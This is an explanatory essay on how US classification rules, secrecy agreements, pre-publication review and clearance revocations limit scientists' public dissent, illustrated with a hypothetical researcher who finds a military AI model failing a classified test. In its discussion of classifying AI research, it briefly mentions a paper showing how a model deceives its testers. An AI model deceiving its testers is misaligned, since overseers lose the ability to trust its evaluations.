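# Constraints on scientists' public dissent under secrecy and government contracts

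## Secrecy, advice and dissent: the basic terms

Scientists who work on secret government projects, or who advise a government in confidence, accept limits on what they may say afterwards. Some limits protect secrets. Others also discourage public dissent, intentionally or not. Public dissent means saying publicly that a policy, project or decision is wrong, whether or not this reveals a secret. The people who know most about a weapon or a test result often face the tightest limits.

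Secrecy about technical matters is fairly recent. In the nineteenth century and during the First World War, government censors searched newspapers and letters for political and diplomatic information. Kleppner's *Secrecy and Physics* summarises a 2010 talk in which the historian Peter Galison traced technical secrecy to the nuclear and radar projects of the Second World War. It has grown a great deal since. At the same meeting, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said that the American government classified 3.5 million objects in 1994 and 23 million in a recent year, at a cost of nearly ten billion dollars a year.

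### Who may see a secret

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as damaging to national security if released, and that only people with a security clearance may see. In the United States, the rules come from *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order, which is a presidential instruction that binds federal agencies. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage, and labels the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how serious that damage is expected to be.

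Under the same order, a person must meet three conditions before seeing classified information. One is a security clearance, the government's decision that the person may receive such information. The government can later suspend or withdraw the clearance. Another is a signed secrecy agreement, a lifelong contract with the government. The usual version is Standard Form 312, and the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* explains it to signers. Some people sign stricter agreements that require them to submit their writings to an agency before publishing.

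The remaining condition is "need to know". Under the White House's *Access to Classified Information* (1995), another executive order, someone who already holds a piece of information must decide that the newcomer needs that specific piece for government work. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not open every Top Secret file, and two cleared colleagues may have no right to discuss their projects with each other. A scientist who finds a problem may be unable to learn whether anyone else has found it.

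Contractors, the companies and individuals who do government work for pay, carry out much secret work. The 1995 order counts contractors and their subcontractors as employees for purposes of access. An engineer at a private firm thus needs the same kind of clearance as an official, and also has a commercial employer with its own confidentiality rules.

An advisory panel is a group of outside experts who advise a government body, often in confidence. In the United States, Congress, the president or the head of an agency can set one up. According to *Federal Advisory Committees*, by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, a 1972 statute requires these panels to meet in public unless certain conditions apply. GSA, the federal agency that oversees the panels, notes in a brochure that a 1976 statute allows agencies to close all or part of a meeting.

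Governments can also keep unclassified advice private. In 2009 JASON, a group of academic scientists who study defence problems, wrote an unclassified report on science and national security. Aftergood told the meeting Kleppner described that the Pentagon had refused to release the report because it was "deliberative". US presidents make a related claim, executive privilege, to keep internal advice from Congress, the courts and the public. Advisers may therefore have to keep even unclassified documents confidential.

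### The case for secrecy, and for private advice

Some secrecy is easy to justify, because a country that publishes the design of a weapon makes it easier for an enemy to copy or defeat. When a manufacturer claimed the right to show the details of a torpedo to other customers, American courts long ago found that secrecy came with the nature of the work. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a case about a former CIA officer, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit relied on that ruling and added that a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone who can see how it fits with others. The judges used this point to explain why courts should not second-guess classification, but it applies just as well to a scientist who decides alone that a secret is harmless.

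The argument for private advice is that advisers will be less candid if they expect to read their words in a newspaper or defend them before a hostile committee. Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, gives an example in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). American diplomats in China during the Second World War had reported frankly, and Senate committees later pilloried them for criticising the Chinese Nationalists. Thomson writes that officers reporting from Vietnam remembered this and held back about the strengths of the Viet Cong and the weaknesses of the government in Saigon. This is one insider's recollection, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that exposing confidential advice makes later advisers less candid.

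Officials can still decline to act on frank advice given in private. Thomson also describes how the Johnson administration made the Under-Secretary of State, George Ball, its devil's advocate on the war. Ball stated his objections periodically, his colleagues felt they had heard the other side, and the escalation continued.

Secrecy can also protect bad work. The physicist William Happer, who had served on JASON and in the Department of Energy, argued at the 2010 meeting that any large project needs feedback and that secrecy cuts it off. He contrasted the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, which reviewed each other's work vigorously and did well, with secret programmes at the Defense Department and the CIA that lacked independent review and failed. Galison gave a cruder example. After a B-29 bomber crashed in 1948 with civilian scientists aboard, the Air Force withheld the accident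 report from the victims' families on grounds of secrecy, and the Supreme Court backed the Air Force in 1953. According to Kleppner's summary, documents released by 2000 showed that the secrecy claim had no merit.

### Four ways to object

In a hypothetical case, a researcher with a security clearance works for an AI developer, a company that trains advanced AI models. A defence agency relies on one of the company's models for a particular task. In a classified test, she finds that the model fails at that task, and she thinks the deployment should stop.

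The researcher is fictional, but her circumstances are real. By April 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to supply models for classified work, according to press reports collected in Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. Classified networks are used for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models.

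She might do any of four things:

1. Reveal the result, for instance by telling a journalist that the model failed and how.
2. Criticise the deployment from public facts, without mentioning the test.
3. Report the result to someone the law authorises to receive it, such as the agency's inspector general, the independent investigator inside an American government agency.
4. Refuse to work on the system, or resign.

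People often run these together, and talk of "whistleblowing" or "leaking" covers several of them at once. In law they are far apart.

Revealing the result may be a crime, although the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) finds "no blanket prohibition" on unauthorised disclosure in American law. Prosecutors rely mostly on the Espionage Act of 1917, which never mentions classified information. The Act forbids passing on national defence information with a particular intent or state of mind, and the penalty is up to ten years in prison. One government contractor was sentenced to 63 months for giving classified material to The Intercept, a news site. The researcher would also make an unauthorised disclosure if she described the test to her own chief executive and he had no clearance or no need to know.

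Criticism based on public facts is lawful. Victor Marchetti, a CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement, began writing about the agency after he left. The Fourth Circuit held that he could not disclose classified information he had learned at work unless it was already public, but that he could criticise the CIA "as any other citizen may". More than 600 Google employees used the same freedom in April 2026, when they signed a letter asking their chief executive to keep the company's models out of classified work, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026). One of their reasons, that Google would be unable to monitor how the Pentagon used the models, could be argued without disclosing any secrets.

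The researcher is in a worse position because her best evidence is the test. She can write that models of this kind make mistakes and cite published research, but she cannot say that this model made this mistake. If an official replies that critics have not seen the results, she cannot say that she has. She also cannot confirm a correct guess. The judges in the Marchetti case allowed former employees to repeat what was already public, but they did not count rumour and speculation as public, and they let the government bar people in a position to know from confirming them.

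Reporting to an authorised recipient passes on the evidence while keeping it secret. The law forbids punishing people for some of these reports, which lawyers call protected disclosures. In 2019, for example, a member of the intelligence community complained about President Trump's dealings with the president of Ukraine. The lawyer Mark Zaid advised the complainant on how to reach the proper authorities, stay anonymous and avoid retaliation, according to a later decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). However, the recipient, not the person reporting, decides what happens next, and the public may never hear of the matter.

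Refusing or resigning does not in itself disclose a secret, and people who resign can give their reasons publicly or keep them private. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned over the company's agreement to deploy its models in classified settings. Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reports her saying on social media that the company had not deliberated enough about domestic surveillance and about weapons that kill without human authorisation. She could state these objections in full because the agreement was publicly known. The invented researcher could also resign publicly, but she could not disclose her real reason. Leaving a job does not end a secrecy agreement. Marchetti had been out of the CIA for nearly three years when the court enforced his.

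### Three sources of restraint

Criminal law is the restraint most people think of, but it covers the least. It punishes people for revealing certain secrets, not for ordinary criticism.

Contracts can restrict more than statutes do, because people can promise to keep quiet about things that no statute protects. The standard example is Frank Snepp, a former CIA employee who published a book without first submitting it to the agency for review. The government conceded that the book contained nothing classified, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits because Snepp had broken his agreement, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. Private employers also use such contracts, which need not involve national security. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described frustration among employees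 at Google DeepMind in London, who said that binding company rules kept them from speaking publicly about AI.

The last restraint is the loss of access, money or position, which can be used against people who have broken no law or promise. An agency usually has to prove far less to withdraw a clearance than a prosecutor does to convict someone or an employer does to sue for breach. The board that hears appeals from federal employees normally cannot review the decision, although courts can hear a claim that it violated the Constitution. People who lose or are denied a clearance often lose their jobs too, and this happens to ordinary workers as well as famous scientists. Thomas Egan, the employee in the Supreme Court case *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), was a labourer at a submarine refit yard who lost his post when the Navy denied him a clearance.

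In August 2025 the Trump administration revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. It accused them of politicising intelligence for personal or partisan ends, according to Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (2025). Critics cited in the Marshall Independent's *Trump admin revokes security clearances of 37 current and former govt officials* (2025) said such revocations could discourage dissent.

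One of the 37, a veteran of 41 years in intelligence, described the experience in *Purged by Tweet*, published by The Steady State, a group of former national security officials. The author received no warning and no specific allegation, and believes the aim was to frighten those still serving. This is one side's account, and it cannot show how many people fell silent. But it includes an email that a colleague sent on the day of the announcement, asking whether the author's writings had really been so directly anti-Trump. Without an official explanation, the colleague assumed that lawful public writing was the likely cause, and anyone else who made the same guess had a reason to write less.

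Zaid also lost his clearance, and sued. In December 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to restore it, describing the case as "the government's retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance*, 2025). So a court can sometimes undo this kind of penalty, but Zaid, unlike most scientists, specialized in this field of law. The case also shows that the penalty can reach a lawyer who helped a client use the proper channels.

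Insiders often keep silent without being threatened, for a reason Thomson called the "effectiveness" trap. An insider's influence depends on access and a reputation for being useful. Each objection weakens that influence, so the insider lets this issue go to keep influence for the next one, then reasons the same way when the next one comes. Thomson saw wealthy and famous men, with little left to gain, keep silent rather than lose their connection with power. They were policy officials rather than scientists, but an adviser whose standing depends on being invited back faces the same choice.

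Public dissent by a contractor's employee can also put the company's money at risk. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to 200 million dollars each with several AI developers. Even if the hypothetical researcher published a careful article based entirely on public facts, her employer could move her to other work or the agency could withdraw her clearance. She would then have no way of knowing whether the model passed the next test.

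## How information becomes classified

Information becomes classified when an official judges that releasing information of that kind would harm the country. Everyone who later writes it down copies the marking, so a researcher whose model failed a classified test will probably never meet the person who made the result secret. Both steps follow the White House's 2009 order on classified information, *Executive Order 13526*, which no later president had replaced by August 2026. That month, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, cited the order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

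### Who may classify, and on what grounds

An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority", the power to declare something secret for the first time, which presidents delegate in writing. The government must own, control or have produced the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. The information must belong to one of eight subject categories. And the official must expect its release to cause damage to national security that the official can describe.

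The condition about ownership and control protects most private science. If a university group trains an AI model with its own money and on its own behalf, no official can classify the resulting paper under this order. The group loses that protection when it works on a defence contract. The subject categories then offer little protection, since they include scientific and technological matters "relating to the national security" and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems. These categories easily cover a report that a military AI model fails at its task.

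The level of classification depends on the expected harm: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must not classify it, and one who is in doubt about the level must choose the lower one. But the first rule creates no rights that a court could enforce.

According to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), 1,661 officials held original classification authority in the 2024 fiscal year. Of these, 694 could classify up to Top Secret and 963 up to Secret. The other four could classify only at the Confidential level, which ISOO has recommended abolishing.

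Contractors' staff often produce the information but have no authority to classify it. If an engineer at an AI developer comes across something that seems to need classification, the order requires the engineer to send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Until the agency decides, the engineer must treat the information as secret.

### How a marking spreads

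Anyone who quotes, summarises or rewords classified material must carry its marking over to the new document. Officials call this derivative classification, and it requires no special authority. The marking can also come from an agency's classification guide, which lists kinds of information and the level for each. If a guide lists the failure rates of a targeting system as Secret, the hypothetical researcher's report becomes Secret when she includes one of those rates.

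Nearly all classification decisions are derivative. ISOO's *2017 Report to the President* counted 58,501 original decisions in fiscal year 2017 and over 49 million derivative ones, more than 800 for each original decision. The larger figure comes from agencies' own estimates, which ISOO found difficult to verify.

The guides therefore matter a great deal, but many are poor. ISOO's inspectors read 38 of them for the 2023 report and found that 70 percent broke at least one of the order's requirements. In 2024 they read nine and found fault with eight. Some faults were clerical, such as a missing signature, but others were more serious. About a third of the guides in the 2023 sample did not properly list the classification level for each piece of information, and ISOO (2024) concluded that inaccurate guides "lead to the proliferation of improperly classified information".

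Two other rules affect scientists who want to argue in public. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. And a leak does not lift a classification, so a cleared scientist may have to keep quiet about a leaked document that uncleared colleagues are already discussing. Officials also sometimes classify work after it is finished, as they did with work by Theodore Postol, a critic of missile defence.

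### How long a secret lasts

The official who classifies information must set a date or event for declassifying it. If no earlier date suits, the information stays classified for ten years, which the official can extend to 25. These limits do not apply to information that would identify a human source or to key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. In 2017, officials chose ten years or less for 66 percent of their original classification decisions.

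In practice, secrets last longer. Agencies review old records before releasing them, and ISOO has told the president that agencies cannot keep up with the paper records, let alone the digital ones, so most of these records will probably never be declassified. Members of the public can ask for a review of a particular document and then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main national security departments and the National Archives. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals and had about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take more than eighty years.

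People who get a decision on appeal often win. Of the 33 documents in the 14 appeals, the panel released 20 in full and 6 in part. But one set concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961 and another the Gulf War of 1991, so the releases came far too late for anyone who had wanted to argue about the policy. More than half of the backlog exists because agencies missed their own deadlines. In an August 2026 article, ISOO announced new procedures for dealing with it. The panel will now look for rulings that settle many appeals at once, and can vote to send overdue cases back to the agencies.

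### The ban on hiding mistakes, and how to challenge a marking

The order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. It also forbids them to classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security".

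The words "in order to" make this protection for critics weaker than it looks. A marking can spare an agency embarrassment and still be lawful if the official had a genuine security reason. A critic has to show that the official's motive was improper, usually without seeing the file.

People with lawful access to the information can challenge its marking. Under the order, they are "encouraged and expected" to do so when they believe in good faith that the marking is wrong. Agencies must offer review by an impartial official or panel, protect challengers from retribution, and tell them they can appeal to the interagency panel.

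Few people use the procedure. In fiscal 2017 agencies received 721 formal challenges, 24 percent fewer than the year before and roughly one for every 68,000 derivative decisions. They upheld the classification in 638 cases, overturned it in whole or part in 58, and closed the rest for administrative reasons. The next year's report omitted the count, as Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) pointed out. ISOO has since reported on the few challenges that reached the interagency panel. The panel received one in 2023, which did not meet the criteria for acceptance, and one from the National Security Agency in 2024. It upheld the classification in the 2024 case but told the agency to mark more precisely which parts were secret.

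The pattern of challenges in 2017 suggests that more than a few markings are incorrect. The Defense Department accounted for 677 of the challenges, and just three came from the six largest intelligence agencies combined. It is hard to believe that those six made only three doubtful decisions in a year. ISOO also found that many agencies' compliance with basic requirements, including the duty to set up a challenge procedure, was unacceptably low.

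The hypothetical researcher could challenge the marking on her test result, but she might lose for a good reason. An enemy could exploit a weakness in a military system, so the marking may be proper even if the deployment is a mistake. The procedure determines whether the information should be secret and does not review the decision to deploy the system. It also does not cover manuscripts submitted for pre-publication review. Los Alamos cleared an article by its employee James Doyle at that stage, then decided it was classified.

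### How much needs to be secret

In 1970 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that most classified technical information did not need to be classified. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the panel, and its members included Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy* quotes the panel's main estimate, that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could profitably fall by "perhaps as much as 90 percent". The panel proposed classifying less information, and for shorter periods.

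Classification slows the movement of technical information within the country that imposes it, and the panel thought it might "easily do far more harm than good by stifling critical discussion and review". The members thought the United States might gain more than it lost by giving up secrecy altogether, though they rejected this as impractical at the time. The panel's figure of 90 percent, which it qualified with "perhaps", is a judgement and not a measurement, but it carries weight because the members were defence scientists with long experience of secret work.

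Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had led the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1994 that the Energy Department had cut passages unrelated to national security from his diary, and wrote that secrecy had "run amuck". But at the 2010 meeting that Kleppner described, Aftergood said this was not true of physics, where much had been declassified, particularly on fusion.

In October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, wrote that outdated procedures led to "incorrect classifications" and trapped vital data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. He ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents, to begin within 180 days. Such tools might apply classification guides more consistently, but they would also reproduce the guides' faults.

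### Information that is born secret

The classification described so far requires an official to make a decision about information in which the government has some stake. Nuclear weapons information is secret by default, without any such decision. Private scientists began this secrecy in 1940, before the United States had a bomb project, when physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld some of their results from journals to keep them from Germany. One unpublished paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

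Congress then made secrecy compulsory. Kleppner traces the change through the drafting of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The bill submitted in 1945 would have left information free unless someone specifically classified it. The version that President Truman signed withheld information unless someone specifically declassified it, which gave rise to the phrase "born secret".

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. The definition does not mention who produced or owns the data, so on a literal reading, a physicist with no clearance, contract or access to secrets could create Restricted Data. It is a crime to disclose such data with reason to believe that this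 will harm the United States or help a foreign country. The Act also lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

American law does not bind physicists in other countries. In 2009 a Brazilian physicist published a 400-page book on the physics of nuclear explosives. It drew mostly on public literature but included his own simulations of an American thermonuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency urged Brazil to restrict the book. The Brazilian government defended the author, who became a public hero.

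### The case against *The Progressive*

The United States tested this power against the press in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political monthly, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance. He had worked out the design principle by reading encyclopedias and other published material, touring weapons plants, and interviewing scientists and officials. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons without stopping anyone from getting the weapons. The magazine sent the material to the Energy Department to check its accuracy, and the government sued to stop publication.

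Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, issued a temporary order and then, on 26 March 1979, a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to a bomb, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage freedom of the press, while wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war. Several scientists gave evidence for the government, including Hans Bethe. The Atomic Energy Commission had censored Bethe's own article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

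The editors refused to apply for clearances because clearances would have bound them to secrecy, so they could not read parts of the evidence in their own case. While the injunction was in force, a researcher found reports containing similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them after declassifying them by mistake. Warren still refused to lift the injunction.

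The case ended before a higher court ruled on it. In September 1979 a small Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information by Chuck Hansen, who studied nuclear weapons as an amateur. The government dropped its suit the next day because it no longer had a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The injunction had blocked publication for six months. No appeals court has decided whether the government can constitutionally treat a private citizen's own deductions as born secret, so supporters of the doctrine can cite Warren's injunction, while opponents can cite the government's decision to drop the suit.

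### Secrecy orders on inventions

A second statute, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, applies to private researchers who seek patents. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency believes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. Inventors who obey can claim compensation, but publishing anyway can lead to loss of the patent and up to two years in prison.

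By the end of 2009 the government had more than 5,000 inventions under its control, including 103 added that year, according to Kleppner's summary of Aftergood's talk. The patent office's annual totals had risen to about 6,000 by the early 2020s. Aftergood had asked for information on the list of inventions but received no reply. He observed that nobody had tested the Act against the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Inventors have a reason to accept the orders quietly, because they sought a commercial right from the government and can ask for money instead.

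### Could the government classify AI research?

These rules can already apply to some AI research. Officials can classify work that a developer does for a defence agency. A cleared employee who learned her own company's results through the classified cyber tests in the White House order of June 2026 could not publish them either. The order does not restrict the rest of the company's research. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts.

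Secrecy orders could in principle cover AI inventions too, but they depend on a patent application. They don't apply when a company keeps a training method as a trade secret or a scientist posts a paper online without filing for a patent.

To control private AI research as a whole, the government would need something like the Atomic Energy Act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines such a scheme. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under the scheme, agencies could classify certain kinds of research, including work done outside government, and publishing it would carry penalties similar to those for other classified information. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. They think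 Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts now expect it to clearly authorise major agency decisions.

They support the comparison with the record since 1945, but say only that secrecy "may" have contributed indirectly. Nuclear weapons have been used twice in war, both times in 1945. Nine states now have them, and there is no widely publicised case of a private group acquiring them. The caution about secrecy is right, because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make, and that alone could explain why no private group has a bomb.

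The main constitutional objection to classification is that it would stop people from publishing, rather than punish them afterwards. American lawyers call this a prior restraint, and courts presume it unconstitutional. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. The government would then have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They discuss the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s challenged a rule requiring a licence to export his encryption software. A district court agreed that the software was speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent, so whether code counts as speech remains unsettled.

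Judge Warren accepted a restraint of this kind in *The Progressive*'s case, but he was considering one article, about a weapon whose effects everyone knew. A law that classified a whole field would restrain papers before anyone had written them, and few single papers on training methods could meet the test of immediate danger. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the scheme might depend on persuading a court that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, meets that test.

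They also suggest an alternative, which is to regulate models instead of papers. A licensing system, like those for aircraft and medicines, would require a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it. They argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and that even if it did, courts would probably accept licensing with proper procedures. This seems the stronger legal position, and it would leave researchers free to criticise, but it would not stop a dangerous method from spreading through a published paper.

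Classification might not stop that either. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with an international ban on some AI research. He cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each took the computing capacity of fewer than eight high-end AI chips to develop. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, which are easier to detect. In an estimate he calls speculative, Scher also expects criminal penalties to cut the effort spent on such research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.

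His 28 possible methods of enforcement include pre-publication review of sensitive work and secure channels for whistleblowers. He leaves open which research to restrict, the question that matters most for public dissent. A paper showing how a model deceives its testers warns the public but may also help someone build a more deceptive model. If officials classified it, the author could still say that the model was dangerous, but readers would have to take that on trust. The 1970 panel's complaint about stifled criticism would then apply to research on AI risks. The current executive order's protection for basic research would not help, because Congress can override the order by statute.

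## Secrecy agreements, pre-publication review and clearances

The secrecy agreement that people sign before seeing classified information remains in force after the project and the job end, and usually after the person's career ends. In a March 1983 directive, President Reagan made signing such an agreement a general condition of access for both officials and contractors' staff, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. By the end of 1987, 2.5 million government employees had signed the standard form. The number of contractors' employees who had signed it was unknown, according to GAO's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreements*.

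### What a cleared person signs

The current standard agreement, Standard Form 312, came into use in June 1988, according to GAO's *Information Security*. Signers of the previous form had promised to protect "classifiable" information, which could include anything an official might later decide to classify. Members of Congress objected, and the new form dropped the word.

Someone who signs Standard Form 312 promises never to give anyone classified information without first checking that the government has authorised that person to receive it. The promise covers remarks heard in a meeting as well as marked papers. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must ask an authorised official before they disclose it. These duties last until the government releases the signer in writing.

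A signer who breaks the agreement can lose the clearance and the job, and may face prosecution. The government can ask a court to forbid a disclosure in advance, and it can claim any money the signer earns by revealing classified information. But a scientist who signed only this form does not have to submit manuscripts for review. She can write a book attacking a weapons programme and keep the royalties as long as nothing in it is classified, though she risks these penalties if she misjudges what is.

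A regulation reproduced on FindLaw, a legal reference site, also allows agencies to require the form from licensees and grant holders who have access to classified information. The requirement can therefore apply to university scientists too.

Congress requires these agreements to include a savings clause. It began in 1987 by refusing to fund agreements that lacked one, and made the rule permanent in a 2012 whistleblower statute. The clause preserves signers' existing rights to communicate with Congress, to report lawbreaking, gross waste or a specific danger to public safety to an inspector general, and to use other whistleblower protections. ClearanceJobs (2013), a trade news site, reported that the 2013 revision of Standard Form 312 added two paragraphs to this effect. More than four million people with access to classified material were to sign the revised form.

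The clause creates no new right. A researcher who sees a military AI model fail a classified test can report the result to an inspector general only if another law allows it. The clause then stops the agency from using the secrecy agreement she signed against her. It does not protect her if she gives the result to a newspaper.

### Who must submit their writing

People with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), classified information from particularly sensitive intelligence sources and methods, sign a second, stricter agreement. It requires pre-publication review, meaning they must submit their writings to the government before publishing them. The Justice Department's version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prepublication review*, applies to everyone in the department with SCI access. The CIA also requires its staff to submit their writings for review.

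Reagan's 1983 directive contained a wider review requirement, which he suspended after Congress objected. GAO found that agencies continued to have employees sign forms that included the requirement.

The duty to submit work for review covers articles, speeches written in advance, and even fiction, if they contain, appear to contain or draw on the protected material. An author cannot avoid it by having a spouse or ghost writer do the writing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the author must submit a draft before showing it to a publisher, a co-author or anyone else without authorised access. This is awkward for scientists, who normally pass drafts to colleagues to find mistakes.

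The Justice Department exempts pieces from pre-publication review if they contain only personal opinion and neither state nor imply any covered fact. This exemption helps a scientist much less than a former official who wants to say that a war was wrong, because a technical objection to a weapon consists mostly of facts.

Reviewers may remove classified information, but the Justice Department's rule forbids them to cut unclassified passages that are critical or embarrassing. The CIA can also refuse people who still work for it permission to publish unclassified writing that would impair their work, interfere with the agency's functions or harm foreign relations.

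The SCI agreement gives an agency 30 working days to reply. At the Justice Department, an author can then appeal to the deputy attorney general, who has 15 days to respond, and then go to court. Meanwhile, the author must keep the disputed passages private.

Agencies often miss the deadline for reviewing books. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, waited about eleven months for a decision on his memoir. Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator who wrote about the torture of detainees, waited more than seven months. Delays this long prevent an author from using a book to influence a vote in Congress that is a month away.

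### Why the courts accept review

In its 1972 ruling on former CIA officer Victor Marchetti, the Fourth Circuit treated pre-publication review as a reasonable condition of a job that involves secrets. The judges reasoned that the government must be able to keep its secrets, and that Marchetti had agreed to help it do so in return for access. Because the agreement restrained speech before publication, they also set limits. The CIA should not block information that was already public, it should respond within 30 days, and Marchetti could ask a court to review a refusal.

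Judicial review protected authors less than it appeared to. When Marchetti and a co-author submitted a book, the CIA first demanded 339 cuts and later reduced them to 168. A trial judge found that the government had proved its case for only a small share of these. The Fourth Circuit overturned that finding in 1975, reasoning that courts should presume officials classify information properly. By then the publisher had printed the book with blank spaces in place of the cuts.

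Frank Snepp, a former CIA employee, published *Decent Interval* (1977), which criticised the CIA's conduct during the fall of Saigon, without submitting the manuscript to the agency. The book contained nothing classified, but Snepp had promised in 1968 to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. In 1980 a majority of the Supreme Court held that he had broken a relationship of trust as well as a contract. The majority reasoned that a former officer who relies on his own judgement may reveal something that the CIA, with its wider view, would have recognised as harmful.

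An appeals court had left the government to seek punitive damages from a jury. The Court thought that remedy too uncertain to deter anyone and gave the government all of Snepp's earnings from the book, without full written briefs or oral argument on the question. Three justices dissented, arguing that the agreement existed to protect confidential information, that the book contained none, and that the Court had invented a severe penalty to enforce prior restraint on a citizen's criticism of his government.

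The dissenters had the stronger argument about whether the penalty fit the breach, since it would have been the same for a book full of secrets. But the majority had a practical concern that if authors could skip review whenever they were confident their work contained no secrets, the review would miss those who were wrong. The Justice Department's rule cites *Snepp* for the point that failing to submit is itself a breach.

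Five former officials and military personnel, including Goodman and Fallon, sued in 2019 to challenge the whole review system. The lead plaintiff was Timothy Edgar, a former intelligence lawyer. The plaintiffs argued that the agencies gave no fair notice of what authors must submit, left officials sweeping discretion to suppress speech, and lacked the safeguards that courts require of censors elsewhere. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit. According to a summary by the legal reference site Justia, the court found the review systems "reasonable" and clear enough both for authors deciding what to submit and for reviewers deciding what to cut.

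The choice of legal test largely decided the case. When a city requires a licence to show a film, courts ask whether the censor must decide quickly, go to court itself and bear the burden of proof there. But under *Snepp*, the government has to show only that its restrictions on employees are reasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

### Does review silence lawful opinion?

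Pre-publication review can discourage criticism even when reviewers act in good faith. Authors who cannot tell whether an article needs approval, how long approval will take or what reviewers will remove have a reason to write about something else. Retired officials also know that their reviewers may work for the agency they are criticising. The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody can count the articles that people decided not to write.

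The government replies that nobody has to take a job with access to secrets and that, as the courts have held, authors cannot judge alone what is harmless. It adds that review protects authors, who can point to an official approval if anyone later accuses them of a leak. This last argument holds only if agencies stand by their approvals.

John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, submitted a critical memoir for pre-publication review in December 2019. The career official handling the review concluded in April 2020 that the book no longer contained classified information, but a political appointee then began a second review. Bolton published in June 2020 without written approval. A judge refused to stop the book because copies had already gone out, but warned that Bolton might lose his profits. The Justice Department dropped its case a year later. An employee who still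 needs a clearance has more to lose than Bolton, who could afford the legal fight and had already left the government.

### The clearance as a lever

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court explained why judges rarely examine clearance decisions. The Navy had denied a clearance to Egan, a labourer at a submarine yard, because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had no power to decide whether the denial was justified.

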